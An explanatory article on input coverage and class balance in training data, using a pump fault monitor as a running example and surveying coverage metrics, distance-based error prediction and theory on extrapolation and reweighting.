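# Input coverage and class balance in training data, and their effect on generalisation

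## What coverage and class balance mean

In machine learning, coverage is the extent to which a training set has enough examples across the range of inputs that matter in use. Class balance is how evenly those examples are divided among the categories, or classes, that a model has to tell apart. With poor coverage, the model has no examples to learn from in some region of its inputs, while poor balance means it has only a few examples of some class, often the one its users care about most. Practitioners tend to call both problems "unrepresentative data", but fixing one may not help with the other.

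### Supervised learning and a pump

Both terms belong to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that pair an input with a label. The input is a list of measured properties, called features, such as the load, speed and vibration of a pump. The label is the right answer, here "faulty" or "normal". A training algorithm compares the model's outputs with the labels and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. The input space is the set of all inputs the model could receive. A trained model returns an answer for every input in that space, even if no training example is nearby.

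Statisticians treat training examples as draws from a probability distribution, and classical theory assumes that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes this assumption in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which defines generalisation capability as good performance on unseen data from the training distribution. By that definition, a model can generalise well and still fail on inputs from outside that distribution.

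A monitor that detects faults in an industrial pump might be trained on 10,000 records, of which 100 show a fault and 9,900 are normal. Faults are the minority class. The imbalance ratio is the number of majority-class examples divided by the number of minority-class examples, which is 99 to 1 in this case. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 99% of the records.

Dividing load and speed into ten equal bands each gives a grid of 100 cells. Sixty cells contain at least one record. No record lies above 80% load, so the top two load bands account for 20 of the 40 empty cells. The other 20 are combinations of speed and lower load that do not appear in the data.

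### How use can depart from training

The support of a distribution is the part of the input space where it has nonzero probability. In a density shift, training and use share the same support, but some regions are more or less common in use than in training. This happens when a pump that used to run mostly at 30% load now runs mostly at 60%, and the training data already includes records at 60%. In a support shift, use includes regions where the training distribution has no examples, as when the operators push the pump to 90%. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) makes a similar distinction between a change of distribution and a change of support.

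The boundary of the training distribution's support matters because the distribution determines how labels relate to inputs only inside it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the relation is arbitrary outside the support. If records at 90% load are outside it, for example, any rule for labelling them fits the training distribution equally well. Some fields avoid this problem by assumption. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) gives the positivity assumption of causal inference as an example.

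A cell can be empty in the data even if it lies inside the support. If the pump enters a cell once in 20,000 records on average, a set of 10,000 records has about a 60% chance of missing it. But if the operators capped the load at 80% throughout the recording period, the top 20 cells are outside the support. With real data, nobody knows the distribution exactly, so researchers draw the line by convention. For instance, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) counts an image as out of support when it is less than a fifth as likely under the reference distribution as under the shifted one.

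Much of the literature instead uses the term covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outputs for a given input stays the same. The term covers both density shifts and support shifts. For example, covariate shift occurs when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night, a case described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). If the training set contained no dark images, this is also a support shift.

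Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in the proportions of the classes while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. For example, label shift occurs if the pump ages and its fault rate rises from 1% to 5%, but each kind of fault looks the same as before. Label shift and covariate shift can overlap. If the readings identified every fault with certainty, a rise in faults would change the mix of inputs but not the correct label for each input, which fits both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes the ambiguity by using "covariate shift" only when the inputs typical of each class also change.

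### Why one problem can occur without the other

If the engineers balance the pump's classes by including each fault record 99 times, the set has 9,900 fault records and 9,900 normal ones, for an imbalance ratio of 1. The records still occupy the same 60 cells, and none lies above 80% load. If the engineers instead discard all but 100 normal records, the ratio is also 1, but the remaining 200 records may well occupy fewer cells than before.

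A dataset can also have complete coverage and unbalanced classes. If the engineers run the pump until each of the 100 cells holds 100 records, the data cover the whole grid. If faults still occur in 1% of records, about 100 of the 10,000 records are faults, and the ratio of normal records to faults is still 99 to 1.

Training data can be balanced across classes and still have a gap in coverage. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) has such a gap by design. Its simulated records of spacecraft mechanisms are balanced across fault modes in every training and test set, but one test set of 400 records has operating temperatures outside the range of the 8,000 training records. Taxonomies of data faults also list the two problems separately. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) has one entry for coverage bias, where the data omit whole subpopulations or contexts, and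 another for class imbalance, although it names imbalance as one of the factors behind coverage bias.

Coverage gaps and class imbalance overlap when coverage is measured separately for each class. If 100 faults are scattered at random over 100 fully covered cells, about 37 cells will have none. In those cells, the monitor has plenty of normal records but no example of a fault. Image datasets have the same kind of gap. In *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how often each attribute, such as a wing colour, appears within each class. In CUB, a bird photograph dataset with 200 classes and 312 attributes, 53.9% of the 62,400 possible class-attribute pairs had no training example.

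Balancing the classes barely changed how the pairs ranked by coverage. The rank correlation between coverage in the full data and coverage after balancing was between 0.993 and 1.000 on three datasets. It was 0.800 on a fourth, which has only four pairs, so a single swap of neighbours would produce that figure. Ahammed and colleagues define coverage as a share within each class, and changing the size of a class does not alter the shares inside it, so balancing is not a suitable way to improve coverage.

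They add that some of the empty pairs in CUB may be combinations no bird could have. Similarly, the pump may be physically unable to reach some of its 20 empty cells at lower load. Such gaps are harmless, because coverage concerns only the part of the input space that matters in use.

### Covering the input space or mirroring the population

A "representative sample" can mean a miniature of the population, with every group present in its true proportion, or a sample that covers the population's variety, with something from every relevant part but not necessarily in proportion. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) traced the confusion between these meanings to a series of papers that the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller began in 1979. Among 108 papers that introduced datasets at a 2021 machine-learning conference,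 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to the miniature. The term is best kept for a miniature of the population the model will serve.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared mirroring and covering samples on US census data. Using only records from California, they fitted linear models that predict the logarithm of a person's income from features such as age, education and hours worked. Each sample contained a fifth of the training records. The mirroring sample kept California's proportions of age, sex and race. The covering sample over-represented people with few near neighbours in the data, which gave sparse regions more weight.

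On other Californians, the model trained on the mirroring sample had a mean squared error of 0.7915, compared with 0.8321 for the covering sample and 0.7912 for the full training set. Outside California, the covering sample gave the better model in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average improvement of 4%. How much covering increased the error in California depended on the method. Another covering scheme, which picks sets of records that differ from one another, had an error of 0.7989 there.

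The experiment is better evidence about density shift than about empty regions, because both samples came from the same Californian records. The covering sample changed the proportions of different kinds of people but added no kind that California lacked. Incomes for otherwise similar people probably also differ between states, which makes the test harder than pure covariate shift.

Suppose the pump will in future spend one-thousandth of its time above 80% load, spread evenly over those 20 cells. A mirroring sample of 10,000 records would contain about ten from the whole region, or one for every two cells. A covering sample with 100 records in each cell would contain 2,000 from the region, 200 times its true share. To mirror the population and still have 100 records in each of those cells, the engineers would need about two million records. One sample can both mirror the population and cover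 the grid only if the dataset is very large or the pump spends its time fairly evenly across it.

EASA nevertheless asks for both in its certification guidance. Applicants should assess completeness, for example by dividing the input space into cells along its operating parameters and counting the points in each, as with the pump's grid. The data should also be representative, meaning that its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those in the intended application. EASA acknowledges in its concept paper that assessing completeness takes extensive expert judgement, case by case.

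Importance weighting eases this conflict by counting each training record in proportion to the ratio between its density in use and its density in training. If the engineers can estimate that ratio, they can use a sample that covers the range of inputs in place of one that mirrors their distribution in use. Weighting cannot help in the pump's cells above 80% load, because they contain no training records.

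### Why people expect models to work beyond their data

This expectation depends partly on smoothness. A pump at 81% load probably behaves much as it does at 79%, and a model whose output changes little when its input changes little will give similar answers at both loads. EASA calls this property stability of the model and writes it as ‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, meaning that inputs closer together than δ give outputs closer together than ε. The condition constrains only the model, so if a new vibration sets in at 90% load, a monitor can satisfy the condition and still be wrong about the vibration.

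Shared structure gives a stronger reason for optimism, because a model that has learned the parts of a new combination may cope with the whole. Ahammed and colleagues tested this by choosing 24 pairs of bird class and attribute and deleting the training evidence for each pair. The class kept its other attributes, and the attribute still appeared on other birds. They measured how well the model's internal representation identified the attribute in test photographs of that class. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard model scored 0.675 with all the evidence and 0.665 with none, a difference well within the margin of error. The result is encouraging, but the models started from an image encoder with large-scale prior training, which may have already covered the deleted pairs.

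A model can fail on a new task even when its training data covers all the local rules the task needs. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) notes that the full set of two-digit additions already contains every digit-by-digit rule, including carries, needed for three-digit addition. Very small language models trained on two-digit sums still failed on three-digit ones, so a missing local rule cannot explain the failure.

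Most confidence in a model comes from its test scores. Developers set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and take success on the unseen part as a sign that the model will work in real use.

### What a random test split cannot reveal

Test data is usually chosen at random. For the pump, that might mean 8,000 records for training and 2,000 for testing, all from the same 60 cells. Test accuracy is a weighted average, Σ w·a over the cells, where a is the accuracy in a cell and w is that cell's share of the test records. For an empty cell, w is zero. Two monitors that agree in the 60 occupied cells but give opposite answers everywhere above 80% load will therefore get identical scores. Repeating the split or collecting ten times as many records under the same load cap will not reveal the difference.

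Rare faults, by contrast, will appear in the test data. About 20 of the 2,000 test records will be faults, so the test results will show if a monitor misses most of them. The measured share of faults caught will be rough, because each fault changes it by five percentage points.

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) explains that a random split measures average performance under the dataset's current distribution and guarantees nothing once that distribution changes. In the addition experiments, for example, a simple baseline that pieces together digit rules from the training sums got every answer right on a random fifth of the two-digit problems. It failed when the split withheld particular digit pairs or patterns of carrying.

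Some real datasets behave similarly. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) reports R², the share of variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. On one set of student records, a linear model averaged 0.242 on random splits. When the split held out whole groups, R² fell to −0.097, worse than predicting the average for everybody. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the fall, because the gap between training and random-test scores was only 0.105. On a larger dataset in the same audit, holding out groups made little difference. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) used splits that left parts of the feature space thinly represented in training. On Reddit posts, four hate-speech detection models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, dropped to between 0 and 25% in most runs of the harsher split.

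For the pump, the equivalent is to withhold every record between 70% and 80% load, train on the rest, and test on the withheld band. This measures how well the monitor performs one band past its training data, which is useful before raising the load cap. However, the test only covers loads around 75%, and no split of the existing records can test the monitor at 90%.

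## How coverage and balance are measured

A random test split misses the same regions as the training set, so engineers also examine the data directly. Most of the measures they use don't require a trained model. All of them depend on choices, such as which features to include and where to set the boundaries between bands of values, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same data.

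### Counting examples in each subgroup

The simplest measure is a count of records. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) defines a pattern as a set of values for some of a dataset's attributes, with the others left open. For the pump, "load of 80–90%, any speed" is a pattern. A pattern's coverage is the number of records that match it, and the pattern is uncovered if that number falls below a threshold. The paper suggests a threshold of about 30, a rule of thumb from statistics.

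Every narrower pattern inside an uncovered pattern is also uncovered, so a full list would be repetitive. A maximal uncovered pattern is an uncovered pattern that becomes covered when any one of its fixed values is left open. For example, "load of 80–90%, any speed" matches no records, but leaving the load open matches all 10,000, so the pattern is maximal. "Load of 90–100%, any speed" is also maximal, and together the two patterns account for 20 empty cells. An empty cell at lower load is a maximal uncovered pattern only if its load band and its speed band each contain at least 30 records.

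The list can still be very long. Asudeh and colleagues construct a table with as many yes/no attributes as rows, in which each row has a single "yes" in a different column. With 20 rows and a threshold of 11, the table has 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns. Real datasets usually have far fewer, but someone still has to review them and remove the impossible ones, such as teenagers with graduate degrees.

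Continuous features also require a choice of where each band starts and ends. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, give the example of a grouping that makes a 35-year-old "young" and a 36-year-old "old". For the pump, 30 records at 31% load are enough for the whole 30–40% band to count as covered, even if no record is near 39%.

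Counting is also impossible if nobody has recorded which group each example belongs to, as is common with images. An automatic classifier can fill in the groups, but Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) found in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* that one gender classifier's precision for women was as low as 8% on one dataset. At that precision, only 8 of every 100 images labelled "female" show a woman, so a badly under-represented group could appear to pass the threshold. Mousavi and colleagues instead ask crowd workers whether a batch of images contains at least one member of the group, so that a single "no" rules out the whole batch.

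### Counting combinations of values

Combinatorial coverage comes from software testing, where a small number of interactions between components cause nearly all failures. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a dataset D as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Dᵗ is the set of combinations of t values that appear in D and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones.

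The pump's records include all ten speed bands and eight of the ten load bands, so one-way coverage is 18 out of 20, or 90%. They include 60 of the 100 combinations of speed and load band, so two-way coverage is 60%. If the engineers establish that ten of the missing combinations are physically impossible, excluding them raises two-way coverage to 60 out of 90, or 67%, without any new data.

A dataset can cover every pair of bands without covering every triple. Suppose the engineers add temperature as a third feature with ten bands. A well-chosen set of 100 records can contain every pair of bands, but at most 100 of the 1,000 triples.

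Set-difference coverage compares two datasets with each other. For data from use and data from training, it is

SDCCᵗ(use, training) = |useᵗ \ trainingᵗ| / |useᵗ|,

the share of combinations met in use that training lacks. If the pump visits 70 cells in use and 20 of them have no training record, the result is 20/70, or 0.29. A higher number is worse. The order of the two datasets matters. The other 50 cells appear in both, so 10 of the 60 training cells are absent from use, and the reverse measure is 10/60, or 0.17.

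Both measures register only whether a cell has any records, so one record has the same effect as a thousand. A missing cell that the pump enters once a year has the same weight as one where it spends half its time. A load of 81% counts as missing even if the training set has hundreds of records at 79%.

### Measuring distance to the training data

Distance measures avoid the fixed boundaries of bands. Asudeh and colleagues rescale every feature to the range 0–1 and call a point covered if at least k training points lie within a radius ρ of it. With a radius of 0.05 and k = 5, the pump at 82% load could be covered by records at 78–80% load and a similar speed. At 90% load it is uncovered, because the nearest record is at least 0.10 away. With a radius of 0.12, the same point could be covered. Asudeh and colleagues leave the choice of ρ and k to people who know the application.

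The distance to the nearest training point requires no radius. *V2Rho-FNO* (2026), which presents a neural network for predicting electron densities, uses the formula

d(x) = minᵢ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(xᵢ)‖,

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and Φ converts each input into a list of numbers. To summarise a whole set of inputs, researchers take either the mean of these distances or the largest of them, known as the covering radius. The two can differ greatly. If nine test points lie 0.01 from the training data and a tenth lies 0.31 away, the mean is 0.04 and the covering radius is 0.31.

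Another approach is to check whether a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) treats a prediction inside the hull as interpolation and one outside it as extrapolation. A point z lies inside if there are non-negative weights yᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy z = Σ yᵢxᵢ, where the xᵢ are the training points. Checking this is a standard linear programming problem and does not require constructing the hull. The pump at 90% load is outside the hull, because no weighted average of loads up to 80% can equal 90%.

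The hull does not reveal gaps in the middle of the data, since an empty cell at lower load is still inside it if there are records on all sides. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that a point just outside the hull but close to known points may be easier to predict than one inside it in a sparse area. The hull is also useless when there are more features than training points, because a new point will then almost never fall inside it.

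For images and other complex data, distances between raw inputs are a poor guide to similarity. Moving an object in a photograph a few pixels to the left can change most of the pixel values. Researchers therefore often measure distance in an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent each input. All the distance measures above work the same way on embeddings, but the results depend on the quality of the embedding. *AmbiModBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how cells respond when a gene is altered, notes that being near a training example helps only if similar embeddings imply similar responses. It proposes measuring how much the response can change per unit of distance. If two genes have the same embedding but different responses, that ratio is infinite, and a distance of zero doesn't indicate how large the error will be.

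### Measuring class balance

The imbalance ratio is easy to calculate, but with more than two classes it usually compares only the largest with the smallest. Entropy takes all the classes into account: H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of examples in class i. Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of classes gives a scale from 0, when every example is in one class, to 1, when all classes are the same size. The pump data, with 1% faults and 99% normal records, has a score of 0.08.

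Two datasets can have the same imbalance ratio but very different normalised entropy. Suppose each has 10,000 records and ten classes. In the first, nine classes have 1,100 records each and the tenth has 100. In the second, one class has 5,500 records and the other nine have 500 each. The imbalance ratio is 11 in both, but the normalised entropy is 0.97 in the first and 0.73 in the second. The entropy reflects the second dataset's overall imbalance, but it is close to its maximum of 1 for the first, even though one class has only 100 records.

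Neither index shows whether a class contains a rare subtype. Suppose 90 of the pump's 100 fault records show worn bearings, nine show leaking seals and one shows a cracked impeller. After the engineers include each fault record 99 times, the imbalance ratio is 1 and the entropy is at its maximum. A monitor that misses every cracked impeller can still catch 99% of the faults in the set.

Before the duplication, there was only one impeller record, so counting within subgroups would have exposed the problem. Afterwards there are 99, which passes a threshold of 30, but they all describe the same event. Subgroup counts should therefore include only independent examples.

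### An audit of small-molecule datasets

*Coverage bias in small molecule machine learning* (Kretschmer, Seipp and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these ideas to ten datasets widely used to train models that predict molecular properties such as toxicity and solubility. It compares the datasets with a reference collection of 718,097 molecular structures of biological interest, including drugs, toxins and products of metabolism.

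The study measured the distance between two molecules by adding their numbers of bonds and subtracting twice the number in their largest shared structure. Molecules with 20 and 22 bonds that share 18 are therefore 6 apart. Exact calculation is slow, so the study used a quick lower bound for clearly dissimilar pairs. Computing the distances for a random sample of about 20,000 reference molecules still took 15.5 days on a 40-core processor. The sample was then drawn as a two-dimensional map, and each dataset was placed on it.

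Most of the datasets had no molecules in large areas of the map, and some were concentrated in one or a few areas. Even the largest dataset, with 80,038 molecules, was one of three that differed substantially from the reference collection in their resemblance to natural products. Kretschmer and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to cost, since laboratories measure the compounds they can buy or make cheaply.

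They also counted examples in chemical classes that each contain at least 5% of the reference molecules. For 65 of these classes, every dataset had at least 15 examples. The other classes had fewer than 15 in at least one dataset. They describe the threshold of 15 as arbitrary.

A random test split would miss these gaps, as it does with the pump. Chemists often use a stricter split that withholds whole molecular skeletons from training. Even with that split, almost every test molecule was fairly similar to one in the training data, while large regions of the map had no similar training molecules.

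The map is better at revealing poor coverage than at confirming good coverage. It reduces many dimensions to two, and molecules unlike anything in the reference sample tend to land among existing clusters, so a dataset could look well spread and still be unrepresentative. Kretschmer and colleagues did not measure how much worse models perform in the empty areas.

### Whether coverage scores predict error

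A low coverage score signals a possible problem with the data, but the model may still do well. Asudeh and colleagues note that a gap far from the boundary between two classes may do no harm, since extra points there would not have moved the boundary. But they also cite a model of criminal reoffending that was more than 75% accurate overall yet did worse than random guessing for Hispanic women, who had too few records in the training data.

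Barbiero and colleagues ran the broadest test of the convex hull, training three kinds of classifier on 109 public datasets and comparing F1 scores for test points inside and outside the hull of the training data. The average score was 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside for logistic regression, 0.85 and 0.76 for a support vector machine, and 0.88 and 0.82 for a random forest. Errors were modestly more likely outside the hull. The test points came from random splits, so even those outside the hull came from the same source as the training data. These averages are therefore little guide to harder cases such as the pump at 90% load.

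Combinatorial coverage has a more mixed record. Cody and colleagues trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, the image's average brightness, and the image's region in a compressed representation learned by another network. They compared pairs of factor values in the training and test sets.

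| Rotation | Accuracy | Share of training pairs missing from test images | Share of test pairs missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 75° | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The share of training pairs missing from the test images rises steadily as accuracy falls. But an engineer would normally want the reverse measure, which is how much of the model's input in use was missing from training. That number hardly changes between 15° and 90°, while accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.17.

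The measure worked better on individual images. At 45° of rotation, accuracy was 49% on images whose pairs all appeared in training and 18% on the rest. But at 90°, 6,848 of the 10,000 images counted as covered, and the network classified only 21% of those covered images correctly. About two-thirds of its errors were on covered images. The result also depended heavily on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the compressed representation, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because the other factors barely change when an image is rotated.

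Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, extended the test to six tabular datasets and three classifiers. They calculated the share of training combinations absent from the correctly classified test records and from the misclassified ones. The two shares differed in every case but one. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a smaller group of records usually contains fewer combinations, and errors are usually the smaller group. The exception was a classifier with 48% accuracy, where the two groups were nearly the same size. Using a learned embedding widened the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and narrowed it in three, all three on the same dataset of rice grains.

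Counting whole situations worked little better in a driving experiment. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) described traffic scenes by combinations of nine elements, such as approaching an intersection or having a vehicle ahead. They defined a scene's coverage as min(n, c)/n, where c is the number of matching training scenes and n is the number they considered enough, then reduced the score for more complex scenes. For a planner trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, the correlation between this score and four measures of error was between −0.09 and −0.10. The sign was as expected, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 1% of the variation in error. Braat and colleagues suggest that their scene descriptions omit things that affect performance, and that a planner can still get an unfamiliar scene right, for example by standing still behind a stationary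 car.

### Distance as a predictor of error

Distance measures have produced the strongest results. In *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025), the average distance from test images to their nearest training image had a correlation of 0.97 with error on each of two counting tasks. *CaliPPer* (2026) reports that the performance of models that predict molecular binding decays roughly exponentially with distance from the training data. A curve fitted to labelled examples predicted scores on new, unlabelled test sets with an average error of 0.008 in cross-validation on T-cell receptors and 0.070 in a harder setting.

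These results describe averages over many inputs, and distance is less informative about any single input. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026), the tenth of samples with the largest errors were about 0.8 standard deviations farther from their nearest training neighbours than the other samples were. With a difference of that size, the two groups still overlap a great deal.

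The most detailed validation comes from weather modelling. Marey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is more*, trained a network to turn coarse weather data into maps with one-kilometre detail, using 24 different selections of one to eight months of training data. They measured the distance d from the training months' average temperature and humidity to those of a new month, in standard deviations of the training data. The temperature error was close to 0.83 + 2.95d kelvin. Distance explained 90% of the variance in error, and the number of training months explained 7%. For example, a model trained on one July had an error of 26.7 K in January, and adding a second July left it at 26.6 K.

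Marey and colleagues also compared ways of measuring distance, by how much of the variance in error each explained for months left out of the fit:

| Measure | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Average distance beyond the edge of the training data | 0.934 |
| Distance to the centre of the training data | 0.902 |
| Distance to the nearest training sample | 0.887 |
| Share of samples outside the training data | 0.657 |

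The last measure, like a convex hull test, records only whether each sample is inside or outside the edge, not how far outside it is. A box with a minimum and maximum for each feature worked better than a convex hull for drawing that edge.

The relation is based on only eight distinct months and was least reliable for the coldest and most distant of them. Its 90% prediction intervals contained the true error 78% of the time for January, compared with 95% for other months. The relation is also specific to temperature. The same distance explained 7% of the variance in humidity errors, and wind errors became predictable only after Marey and colleagues added a second distance based on atmospheric circulation.

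*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) found that an input's distance to the nearest training examples was an inconsistent guide to error in models that predict the effects of altering genes. In some cases, the error was lower for more distant inputs.

The covering radius has performed even worse. In 2018 Ozan Sener and Silvio Savarese published a bound, based on this radius, on the gap between a model's loss on its labelled examples and its loss on a larger pool. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, tested whether a smaller radius goes with a smaller gap. It did for the larger training sets on one pool of digit images. But a smaller radius went with a larger gap on a second pool when distances were measured between raw pixels, and also on a set of artificial points.

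On the second pool, selecting examples for a small radius meant labelling isolated images, which left most of the pool farther from the nearest labelled image than random selection did. On the artificial points, the choice between these two methods changed the loss on the labelled examples but hardly affected the loss on the pool. The bound is also too loose to be useful on either pool of images. For the second pool, it is informative only if the radius is below 0.38, but the two most similar images are 1.45 apart, so the radius can get that low only if every image is already labelled and none is left to predict.

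Test error on the image pools most closely tracked the share of images whose nearest labelled neighbour shows a different digit. This share directly measures whether images that are close together show the same digit, but calculating it requires the correct label of every image in the pool.

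## What theory says about regions with no training data

Distance to the training data predicts error only where nearby inputs have similar answers, and a dataset cannot confirm that they do in a region it does not cover. Theorists have worked out which conclusions about such a region are possible and what assumptions they require.

### Why the data cannot settle the answer

Suppose a function fits all 10,000 pump records exactly. Adding a second function that is zero at every record gives another exact fit, whatever values the second function takes elsewhere. Any preference among these functions comes from an assumption. The engineers may state it openly, or it may be built into the training algorithm without their noticing.

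*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. Between −π and π the two differ by less than 0.01, so nobody could tell from slightly noisy measurements in that range which one produced the data. At 2π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9.

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that if we assume only that the true function is continuous (has no jumps), errors outside the support of the training data have no upper limit. For any prediction function and any number c, some process generates the same training data but makes the prediction function's worst-case squared error in use at least c higher than the best achievable.

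Knowing that the correct rule is on a short list of candidates may not be enough either. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers yes/no labels on an infinite set of inputs, with at least three candidate rules. It proves that for any training-set size M, there are M training inputs from which no algorithm can find the correct rule whichever candidate it is. Among any three rules, at least two give the same label to each input, because there are only two labels. Since there are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training set consists of M of those, both rules produce identical training data, and the algorithm's answer is wrong for at least one of them.

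This theorem concerns the worst choice of training inputs, so it does not imply that every gap in the training data prevents generalisation. It does rule out any guarantee based only on the amount of data and the simplicity of the candidate rules. A guarantee also requires a known connection between the inputs in the training set and those outside it.

Yang and colleagues also show that if every input has some chance of appearing in training and the list of candidate rules is finite, a large enough sample achieves any desired accuracy, however rare some inputs are. This guarantee can fail if the training distribution leaves inputs out. In their construction, for every algorithm and every sample size, some candidate rule produces an error above a fixed level at least half the time.

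### What a smoothness assumption guarantees

Let f be the true function and h the model, and let z be the training example nearest to a new input x, at distance d. Suppose f changes by at most K per unit of distance and h by at most L. Between z and x, f can then change by at most Kd and h by at most Ld, so

|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ |f(z) − h(z)| + (K + L)·d.

Mathematicians call K and L Lipschitz constants. Suppose the engineers want to predict vibration, and both the true value and the model's prediction change by at most 0.1 mm/s per percentage point of load. If the model is exact at 80% load, its error is at most 0.2 mm/s at 81% and 2 mm/s at 90%. If a fault raises vibration by 1 mm/s, the guarantee is of no use for detecting it above 85% load, where the model's error could exceed 1 mm/s.

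The engineers can calculate L from the model, and EASA's stability condition similarly limits how fast the model can change. But K describes the pump, and the engineers cannot determine its value above 80% load from records taken below 80%.

In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) take the limits on the slope from the data. They assume that the true function's slope outside the support stays between its lowest and highest values within the support. Suppose vibration is 3.0 mm/s at 80% load and rises by between 0.02 and 0.10 mm/s per percentage point at lower loads. Under this assumption, it must be between 3.2 and 4.0 mm/s at 90% load. The range widens with distance from the data. If a resonance sets in at 85% load, the assumption is false and the true vibration may be outside the range.

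*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* gives a bound on average error:

error in use ≤ error in training + A·(input shift) + B·(label difference).

The input shift is roughly the smallest average distance the training inputs would have to move for their distribution to match the one in use. The label difference compares the labels of the inputs that this move pairs up. A and B depend on how quickly the model and the loss function can change. When the paper applied the bound to 120 enzyme families absent from the training data, the label difference was the main reason predictions failed. Estimating the label difference requires labelled examples from use, so the engineers could not estimate it for loads they have never recorded.

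### What reweighting can and cannot do

Importance weighting requires no smoothness assumption. If ℓ(x) is the model's average loss at input x, its average loss in use is

Σ p_use(x)·ℓ(x) = Σ p_train(x)·w(x)·ℓ(x), where w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x).

The training records therefore give an estimate of the loss in use, as long as each one counts in proportion to w. The price is a less precise estimate. If each record's loss has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ²·Σw²/(Σw)², and a plain average of n records has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

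n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out in its derivation that the formula treats the size of the errors as unrelated to the weights.

Suppose the 70–80% load band supplies 100 of the pump's 10,000 records but will account for half of its use. Each record in the band has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the others has a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 252,500, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/252,500, or about 396 records.

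*Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) proves that, for the survey weights it studies, the effective size per record approaches a constant as the sample grows. For the pump, it is about 0.04. Another 10,000 records with the same mix of loads would raise the effective size from 396 to 792, while adding 100 records from the 70–80% band instead would raise it to 784.

Flexible models do not always need the weights. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) studies kernel methods, which predict from a new input's similarity to the training examples. If w has an upper limit, as it does here, these methods learn at close to the best possible rate without weighting. If w has no upper limit but the average of w² is finite, they still converge on the right answer without weighting, but they need it to reach the best rate.

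The ratio of test density to training density can grow without limit even when the two distributions share the same support, for example if training records become ever sparser as the load approaches 80%. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* handles this case by truncating the estimated ratio. Its guarantees assume that the number of unlabelled inputs grows with the amount of labelled data.

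In other cases the density ratio does not exist. If a controller tied the pump's speed to its load throughout the recording period, all the records would lie on a curve in the plane of load and speed. A curve has no area, so if the operators later set load and speed independently, almost every combination they used would have zero density in training. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) notes that density ratios fail in this way when the training data and the data met in use have different intrinsic dimensions, meaning different numbers of quantities that vary independently.

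Above 80% load, p_train is zero, so w is undefined and reweighting cannot help.

### How the gaps grow with the number of features

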